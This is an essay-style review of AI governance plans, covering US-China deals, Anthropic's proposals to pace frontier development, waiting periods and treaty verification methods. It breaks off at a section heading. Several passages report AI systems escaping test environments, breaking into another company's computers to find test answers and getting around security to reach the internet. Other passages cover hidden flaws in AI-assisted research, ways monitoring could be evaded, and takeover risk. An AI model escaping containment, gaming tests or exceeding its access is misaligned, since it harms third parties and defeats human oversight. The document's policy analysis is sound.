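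Talks fail in the Plan B story because the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance. China's demand is ordinary, since Washington would insist on the same thing, and Plan A succeeds in the other story because Washington accepts that demand. Returning to negotiating verification after a campaign of sabotage would be very hard, because neither side would want the other's inspectors in its data centres.

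### Who keeps the lead

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that governments can use inspections to check whether a rival is keeping a deal, but that inspections can't make the deal worth keeping. Plan A attracts China by letting Chinese companies see American algorithms and catch up, and Washington is likely to refuse for that reason. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

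The scenario's own numbers support Friedman. By 2040 the American share of the world's computing power falls from 80 to 35 percent, while China's rises from 8 to 20, cutting the American lead from ten to one to less than two to one. Plan A would limit this loss by having each side keep a reserve of chips in proportion to what it had before the deal. If the deal failed, both would return to roughly the old balance of computing power, but China would keep what it had learned about algorithms. Davidson worries that this could help China win a later race, but thinks Plan A reduces the danger from misaligned AI by more than it increases the danger of a Chinese win.

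Kokotajlo answers that the United States has its own reasons to slow down. American companies may lose control of their systems, and whoever controls a superintelligence could end American democracy. Neither risk has a close parallel with nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo points out that the United States and the Soviet Union planned strategy together during the Second World War while Soviet spies were stealing from the Manhattan Project. This shows that rivals can cooperate closely without trust, but those two had a common enemy whose armies were already attacking. A deal becomes possible if American leaders come to see AI as a similar threat, because the lead will then matter less to them, but monitoring devices can't make up for it if they don't.

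Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan has no rules for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. Real governments would hesitate to give a rival that much power over their economies without clearer rules. A co-author of the scenario replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome better rules, and thought even this arrangement was safer than a race. MIRI's draft has a rule for settling disputes, but it requires consensus, so either government could block a new ban in a case like this one.

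Friedman would start much smaller, with crisis hotlines, notices and limited access to declared civilian data centres, and treat Plan A as a distant goal. This is a more believable way for rivals to begin, but it might be too slow. Kokotajlo thinks there is about an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

### Whether the monitoring would be ready

The technical dispute is narrower. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, finds that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Friedman replies that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Both can be right, because governments have mostly not made that effort. 80,000 Hours puts the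 initial cost of the hardware at less than $10 billion, so governments could pay for it before reaching a deal. If they wait, the halt at the start of Plan A will have to last longer, or the ceiling will rise before anyone can check it properly.

Davidson objects that Plan A lets companies build far more chips while holding back software. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI 2040 estimates that each tenfold increase makes AI research by AI systems about five times faster. If the deal broke down, a leap to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

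To prevent this, the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where each could easily force the destruction of the other's. Davidson doubts that the threat would work. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own in return, and a few days of hesitation might be too long.

Davidson would rather freeze the number of chips at first and let software improve slowly. The drawbacks are that stolen software is easier to hide than stolen chips, and that large models with readable reasoning are easier to supervise than small, efficient ones. But governments could add chips later, while nobody would want to scrap thousands of valuable data centres. Since the deal has about an even chance of failing within ten years, it seems wiser to start with the step that is easier to reverse.

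### Publishing the research

Plan A would make companies publish nearly all their research, including how they train their models, while customers' conversations and the finished models stayed private. Outside scientists could then spot dangerous methods, and a company could not easily train a secret loyalty into its models.

Secret projects could read the research too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that under full publication they could use about 38 percent of all AI progress, and the public would get 90 percent of the safety-relevant information. Under the strictest secrecy, secret projects could use 7 percent of the progress and the public would get none of the safety information. If selected auditors published redacted reports, the figures would be 24 percent and 40 percent. Full publication looks better if secret projects are small and algorithms improve slowly,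 the same assumptions that support the ten-year estimate.

Companies would also gain less from research that competitors could copy at once. This is meant to slow work on more capable AI, and Plan A proposes subsidies so that safety work doesn't slow as well. But many scientists like to publish, so openness might attract them. Romeo Dean, a co-author, has accepted this point and said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress must come from regulation.

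### Help from systems nobody fully trusts

Plan A also relies on human-level AI to solve alignment before anyone has proved that such AI is aligned. Security can stop a system from escaping, but it can't guarantee that the system's research is honest, and a capable system might hide flaws in its work until it is too late. Security can also fail. By July 2026, an OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and into another company's computers to look for the answers to the test.

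Plan A replies that systems at this level may be similar enough to today's for current methods to work fairly well, and that researchers would have years instead of months to check them. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment alone in a decade, but thinks that huge numbers of honest, fast AI researchers might do it in a few years. MIRI disagrees that anyone could safely get that help, and this is probably the deepest difference between the two plans. Even Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent.

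In the scenario, serious American regulation follows the deal with China, but Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and research, so slowing frontier AI development in the United States would slow them too. That reduces the risk of the United States acting first without a promise from China, though how much depends on how far China can advance by itself.

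## Safety at home first: Anthropic's pacing proposals and their predecessors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an order similar to Kokotajlo's, starting with rules at home, but he would try to widen the American lead over China in the meantime. Both parts of this plan have precedents. MIRI once expected safety research to come before any lasting stability, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 for securing a national lead.

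### Two earlier plans

In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good long-term future to the steps most likely to produce it. People would need a stable period in which to decide what future they wanted. Before that, somebody would have to end the period of acute risk from AI. MIRI expected this to require a new technology, with an AI doing much of the work of inventing it. The AI should have only the abilities needed for that job, because every extra ability would make it harder to align. Its developers would need tight security, a thorough understanding of how their system solved problems, and a large enough lead to spend time on safety. MIRI believed no existing project met all these conditions.

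The steps did not include an agreement between governments. Stability would come from whatever the AI helped to invent, so alignment had to come first. In 2023 MIRI reversed this order. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. The release of ChatGPT had also made policymakers more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI therefore put policy and communications ahead of research, and sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon called the political change only "a glimmer of hope", so MIRI seems to have changed its strategy mainly because it had lost confidence in alignment research. People who are still confident in that research have less reason to make the same change.

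Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* argued that a treaty would be unstable while AI was improving very fast, because a state that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. It proposed that the United States instead protect its laboratories from Chinese spies, develop superintelligence in a government-led project and use part of its lead for safety work. Once China saw that it was losing, the United States would offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI in return for limits on its spread. But China would receive this offer when it had the least power to enforce the deal, so it would have to rely almost entirely on American promises.

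### The argument for a lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) estimates that American models were then at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States tightened its controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The estimate depends mostly on chips. The paper cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

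Anthropic wants this lead partly to keep the Chinese government from using the most advanced AI for repression and war. It also argues that a close race would be less safe, because companies on both sides would hurry to release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and expects them to go best while the United States has a large advantage.

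A company with a comfortable lead has more time for testing, but it has to get that lead first, and Amodei has since acknowledged that being ahead also accelerates the field. Trying to pull ahead gives China a reason to hurry too.

### Amodei's three steps

*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei called AI an existential risk but thought slowing it down was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on companies to slow the improvement of their models.

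Amodei gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the OpenAI agents that broke into another company, Hugging Face, had attacked computers unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

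The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, about the same access as its employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and study how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. They need help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
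3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

Amodei committed Anthropic to taking the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors. Puel describes this as the first time an AI laboratory had promised to act alone, though the measures were modest. Amodei's order of steps differs from that of a July open letter, in which over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to pace automated AI research. According to the think tank IFP, they wanted the government to do this through international coordination, which is Amodei's last step.

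Amodei says the steps don't have to happen strictly in order, so the work is more parallel than sequential, but there is still a good reason to start with the evaluators. Banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff, and a government with similar evaluators inside AI companies could tell whether those companies were slowing down. Without the evaluators, it could hardly promise China that the companies were slowing down. This reason for acting at home first doesn't depend on having a lead.

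### Why not a pause

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very well, so testing their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models. He believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use it for alignment.

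Amodei defines pacing as slowing development without stopping training. In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

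MIRI accepts the point about authoritarian states if only the United States pauses, but the point is much weaker against a halt that also binds China. The benefits of AI are a reason to keep any pause short, but Carlsmith estimates that a delay is worthwhile even if each year of it cuts the risk by one percentage point or less.

Much of the case for pacing depends on the remaining belief, that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has a similar timeline for the danger to Amodei's but draws the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

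### Five principles for a law

The November essay outlines a federal law based on five principles. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a dangerous one, even one meant only for internal use. Every leading company would have to host embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. The last principle is to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei would rather do this by blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds, unless safety and security have improved to match, than by capping the compute that companies use for research.

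American states could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

The speed limit is the most specific of these proposals. After a company develops a significantly more capable model, the law would make it wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to keep companies from reaching the point where each model designs its successor with no human involved. Amodei sees no need to forbid companies from using AI to write routine code and make their chips run more efficiently, as they have for years.

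Companies produce new versions of a model all the time, so regulators would have to decide when the wait begins. The forum user annawang (2026) had suggested a method earlier in November, in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The company sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of the model. For the next 10 days, and eventually up to 90, the company may use that version only for safety testing. It may keep training the model, because a ban on further training would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for instance if the new model were needed to stop a harmful one.

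Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic called the delay proactive. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet.

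### How much time the delays would gain

Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) estimated the effects using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) used the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The first two columns of results below are Lifland's and the third is Gould and Bostock's.

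| Waiting period | AI that can replace human AI researchers | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60–90 days (proposed law) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because a company that cannot use its newest model still has the previous one. Suppose the old model lets researchers work at twice human speed and the new one at four times. If the next model requires 240 days of work at human speed, it would take 60 days with the new model. If the company has to wait 60 days before using the new model, it can do half the work with the old one during the wait and the other half with the new one in 30 days. The work then takes 90 days, so the 60-day wait delays the next model by only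 30 days. Over several generations of models, such delays add up to a few months.

The delay to pretraining achieves even less. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although the model probably understates this a little. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods during the delay, and the next training run will benefit from what they find. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the company's measures to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland views the 14-day wait more favourably because it at least gives a company practice in waiting.

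In estimating the effects of the longer wait, Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The second assumption is generous, since Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models. The estimates are medians, with a wide range on either side.

It is even more uncertain when AI would reach each milestone without any rule. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum user ronbodkin (2026) built a version of the model that separates two research skills. One is predicting whether an improvement found in small experiments will hold up in a large one. The other is judging whether better test results mean an AI model is more useful in practice, which is hard to teach because there is no quick way to check the answer. If AI learns both skills equally fast, the model forecasts that it can do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027. If it learns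 the second at a sixth of the speed, that date moves to February 2029. Changing this one assumption therefore moves the forecast by 20 months, much more than any of these waiting periods would.

If the fast forecast is right, a waiting period that began in January would have only about six months to work. Adding 3.5 to 5 months would help considerably, but Gould and Bostock are right that it falls well short of the extra year or two Amodei wants.

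The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, suggested a longer delay, with companies using only models at least nine months old for AI research. It also described a cap on compute, under which each company might have to spend 70 percent of its compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research that it published, leaving 5 percent for making its models more capable.

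Lifland prefers a cap of this kind to Amodei's capability thresholds. An auditor can measure how a company uses its chips, whereas deciding whether safety has kept up with capability requires a judgement that the company will dispute. But a fixed cap gains the most time early on, when AI is less dangerous and less useful for safety research. A government could begin with a loose cap and tighten it as models improved, though companies would resist each change.

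### Pausing first

Lifland accepts most of Amodei's principles but would reverse the order of the plan. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown or halt with China. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. The government would meanwhile look for ways to slow China down, as in Plan B.

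The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a pause with almost no preparation, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers with existing models. The companies would keep earning revenue, and inspectors would have a simple rule to check. Giving up some of the US lead is part of the purpose, because it would show China that the government takes the danger seriously.

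China could also take advantage of an American pause. Chinese companies would be catching up while American companies waited, so Beijing might prefer to keep talking without reaching an agreement. Lifland's fallback reduces this temptation if China believes that the United States would resume. Announcing a resumption date in advance would make that more believable but leave negotiators little time. START took nine years to negotiate, and the United States might be only months ahead of China.

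Amodei's order avoids this problem, since American companies never stop, but it also uses up time. If Congress spends a year on a domestic law before serious talks begin, models will be more capable by then and China may be closer to catching up.

### Whether the lead is long enough

Lifland's main objection is that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. If American companies slow to half speed, China catches up in 12 months. The American companies do six months' worth of work in that time, so they gain six months. If they stop completely, China catches up in six months, so they again gain six months, the length of their lead.

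Kokotajlo expects slower American progress to slow China too, which would make the American lead last longer. If Chinese companies ran at three-quarters speed and American ones at half speed, the Chinese companies would take two years to catch up, and the United States would gain a year.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is in chips, where the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. American companies could then slow to just over half speed without shrinking their lead. If the most dangerous stage of development would take a year at full speed, it would take 1.9 years at that pace. Using up a six-month lead as well would bring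 the total extra time to about 17 months.

On these assumptions, Amodei's extra year or two is realistic. With the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped to secure, the gain would be two or three years. But in the May paper Anthropic aimed to have that lead by 2028, and Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, so the lead might come too late. Parrack also warns that the lead is largely an illusion if China can steal American models, and that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. The government would have to improve the laboratories' security before it could rely on the extra time. China might also combine the chips of several companies in one project, while American companies continued to divide theirs.

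The comparison also depends on how much time safety needs. Lifland does not think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Neither has strong evidence, since nobody has yet tried to align a superintelligence. The two claims are compatible, because the risk could fall greatly and still be enormous. As an illustration, the AI Futures Project supposed that domestic rules could cut the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

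The disagreement is partly about how much risk to accept. Amodei writes in his November essay that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads this as implying that the United States could achieve it without China. The estimates above make that hard to believe unless alignment is fairly easy. The estimates still support domestic pacing as a first step, because even a year could be valuable and the evaluators would be useful in a later agreement.

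They also suggest that the United States should start negotiating before it has used up its lead. If alignment proves harder than Amodei expects, American companies may discover this only when Chinese companies have almost caught up. Anthropic itself expects talks to go best from a position of strength, and pacing gradually weakens that position.

### What China would be asked to accept

Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) is a hostile response to the September essay. The newspaper, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, quotes Amodei's hope that restrictions on China would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the paper that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back.

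The two aims can be compatible if the United States uses the restrictions to bargain. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026), like Friedman, expects China to reject a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib argues that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that binds both sides, and China could then remove the threat by agreeing. Amodei's plan would keep export controls in place during the talks, and Mowshowitz reports that the November essay supports three bills on China and chips. If the controls are meant to keep the United States ahead whatever China does, they give China no reason to slow down.

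Suspicion of American companies also exists inside Chinese laboratories. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match Liu's own skills within a year. Liu sees no point in slowing down because other companies would build the same models anyway, and especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. This is one researcher's view, but it resembles Amodei's reasoning in January, with the countries reversed.

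The United States could clarify the purpose of its controls by stating which ones it would relax and what limits and inspections it would want in return. China might still refuse, but its leaders would then be rejecting a specific exchange and could no longer say that Washington was offering them only second place.

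## Talks and verification research first: the United States and China

While Amodei and his critics argued about how far American companies should slow down, the American and Chinese governments began talks on AI that did not call for a slowdown. The two governments are starting with contact and may agree on limits later, or not at all. Some researchers want verification work to start early too, with engineers testing ways to check compliance with a treaty before one exists.

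### The September agreement

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, they agreed on a formal AI dialogue that would include a hotline for safety incidents. Bessent hoped the two sides could agree on the main risks, such as out-of-control AI agents and attacks by non-state groups. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the two countries had already held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks.

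*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate statements that the two governments published after Presidents Trump and Xi met. Both statements include a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council expected it "in November 2026". The White House also announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but the Chinese statement still used "AI".

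Neither government explained how the channel would work. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), although American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November, the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

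Suppose American AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did before they broke into Hugging Face, and damaged the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might think the United States had attacked them. A warning from Washington within the hour could correct this, but a government behind a real attack could send the same warning as cover. Chinese officials would therefore want evidence, such as records of what the agents had done, and the American company might regard those records as trade secrets. Agreeing on what evidence to send would be much easier now than during an incident.

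The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees such working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". If the attempt succeeds, officials could keep talking even when their presidents fall out.

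### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Two days later, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supported dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports. On 16 November the United States tightened its chip controls again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi met Trump anyway, so China had not made relief from the controls a condition for talking.

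The presidents met on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump promised not to allow strong regulation that would suppress AI.

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place as a separate session. The presidents did discuss superintelligence, and their governments could count that as the exchange. But five days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November. The article, by Gilad Abiri, suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would bring the talks closer to actual rules.

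The most specific news from Shenzhen was about military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described the understanding in two ways, saying that humans would take part in "any military decisions" an AI makes and that no major military operation would begin without a human. The first description might cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start an attack. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

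In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi set a precedent by agreeing that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months before that. The new understanding seems to extend the principle to conventional forces, where compliance is even harder to check, because an inspector who examined a weapon could not tell whether an officer would review its choices during a war or just approve them all.

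None of this limits how large a model either country may train, how many chips it may own or how much AI research it may automate. Neither side has to admit inspectors or give notice of training runs. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) confirms that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories must keep their lead, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

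### Britain's proposed principles

Britain also wants to start with international agreement, but on principles that many countries would share. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

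A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a dedicated British AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated the international principles should come first. This reverses ControlAI's order, in which countries pass laws at home and then build towards a treaty. Burnham's order makes some sense because most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so a British law would have limited reach. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a domestic law could give British officials practice in the independent checks they want other countries to accept.

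The G20 is also a difficult place to start. Stan reports that the United States has asked the group not to govern AI. Washington might still sign a statement about human control, similar to what Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on military AI, but it would probably resist mandatory disclosure or outside checks. If Britain waits for those measures before it legislates, American reluctance could delay British law too.

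### Why start on verification now

The case for early verification research is mostly about lead times. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, but that most of the methods it examines still require years of research. Both can be true because access can replace technology. Foreign inspectors need few new devices if a government lets them walk through its data centres, but if it refuses, they need equipment to check compliance remotely, and much of that equipment doesn't exist yet.

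Verification research therefore reduces how much the two sides have to trust each other when they sign an agreement. It also commits them to very little. The United States could develop a tamper-proof monitoring device and use it to enforce its own laws even if China never signed.

The table compares the main methods. Its readiness estimates come mostly from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and date from November 2024.

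| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | How many chips a declared site has, and whether any leave | Possible at once if the host allows access | Misses chips that smugglers have taken elsewhere |
| Location checks on the chip | Roughly where each chip is | Needs new chips or an added processor, with better security | A stolen key can fake the location |
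| Activity logs, with samples re-run by inspectors | Whether enough computing is missing for a forbidden training run | Re-running needs a data centre that both sides trust | Small gaps at many sites can add up |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Whether the chips could take part in a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Training methods may come to need less communication |
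| Secure processors attached to chips | Whether a chip is doing the work its owner declared | Under two years to design and test one version | A state may find a way to tamper with them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any violation, including forbidden research | Possible now, with strong precedents | People may be afraid to speak |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large data centres and their power supplies | In use now | Can miss small or disguised sites |

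A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A delayed reply can make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. However, the chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and a smuggler who extracted the key could use it to answer from another computer near the server.

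Activity logs can verify looser limits on training runs more easily, because a run that breaks a looser limit takes more chip time. A data centre with 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would have 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. A training run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would use about 278,000 of them, or just under 4 percent. To show that it had not broken the limit that month, the owner would have to account for more than 96 percent of the centre's chip time. With a limit of 10^25, the owner would have to account for just over 61 percent. A cheat could still combine spare time from several sites or spread a run over many months, so inspectors would have to watch fairly small data centres too.

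Secure processors could make this accounting less intrusive. One design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), places a protected processor beside each AI chip. Without showing inspectors the model, the processor can record parts of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the work the owner declared and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. If someone opens the casing, the device can destroy the chip. Engineers could fit one version to existing chips, so governments would not have to wait for new hardware.

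Two years is still a long time when Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. MIRI allows two to five years for secure remote monitoring as a whole. If governments wait for a treaty before they start developing it, they will have to depend on inspectors for the most dangerous part of that period, or have no reliable checks.

Some forms of verification also depend on progress in alignment. Developers might train AI systems to refuse any work that would violate an international agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones, because it would require solving much of the alignment problem. Both governments might also trust an AI system to examine a model and report only whether the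 model broke the rules. Each would have to be sure that the examining system was honest and that the other side had not tampered with it. So these methods may not be ready by the time a treaty most depends on them.

### Better monitoring and better spying

Even monitoring that works well can make an agreement harder to reach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could still train whatever they liked. Daley thinks they might accept this if both fear surprise and neither expects a short lead to become permanent. If one side believes its lead could be decisive, it has little reason to give a warning, and better monitoring devices would not change that.

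Daley draws three warnings from studies of arms control. One is that the evidence inspectors need is often mixed with secrets they should not see. The same data centre may train a declared model, serve customers and analyse military intelligence. To check the training run, inspectors might ask how the centre's chips are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country could shift its computing to military work in a crisis.

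Better analysis also makes innocent-looking data more useful to spies. An analyst who combined several years of monthly chip-use totals with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements might work out when a laboratory was preparing its next model. The inspected side has to worry about future AI systems too, since its rival can store the data and analyse it again later.

Daley also warns that technical evidence cannot establish how much verification is adequate. Suppose engineers show that a monitoring system has a 90 percent chance of detecting an illegal training run within a month. One government may find this good enough because a cheat would probably get caught. Opponents of the treaty can reply that one illegal run in ten would go undetected for at least a month, and that even one might be too many. Both accept the engineers' figure but disagree about how much risk to take.

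These problems can reinforce one another. A laboratory that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about cheating. Domestic opponents of an agreement cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the laboratory more afraid of espionage. A more powerful monitoring system can therefore reduce the chance of agreement. This is a serious objection to the hope that good enough technology will lead to a treaty, but a weaker one to research into devices that reveal less to inspectors.

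### Testing the methods together

Daley would slow this cycle by having the two sides test monitoring systems together before their negotiating positions harden. Government agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists would measure what each system detects, what else it reveals and how quickly it gives a warning. Speed matters because a warning about a training run comes too late if someone has already copied the finished model. An international group of scientists did similar work on nuclear tests before the test-ban treaty, but took two decades. Daley wants much shorter rounds, which could begin as unofficial or separate national exercises.

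The testers would try to make each system "filterable", meaning that it could report whether the inspected side was complying without passing on anything else, and that the inspected side could check what the system had collected and kept. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks. Nobody has shown that this would work for a whole treaty against a determined state. Daley also wants the testers to agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to try, and to publish how uncertain the results are. Opponents could still object to a treaty, but they would find it harder to invent a technical problem at the last moment.

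Joint tests could teach each side how to evade the verification systems, so the most sensitive results might have to stay with a small panel that both governments trust. The tests would also need hardware that neither government minds exposing. NVIDIA's H200 would be a sensible choice, since China can already buy it with an American licence. A small cluster of H200s in a third country could run both permitted and forbidden workloads while engineers from both countries tried to tell them apart. Bessent's proposal to compare methods of testing models could lead to such tests, though testing whether a model is dangerous differs from checking whether somebody has secretly trained one.

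### Whether talks use up the time

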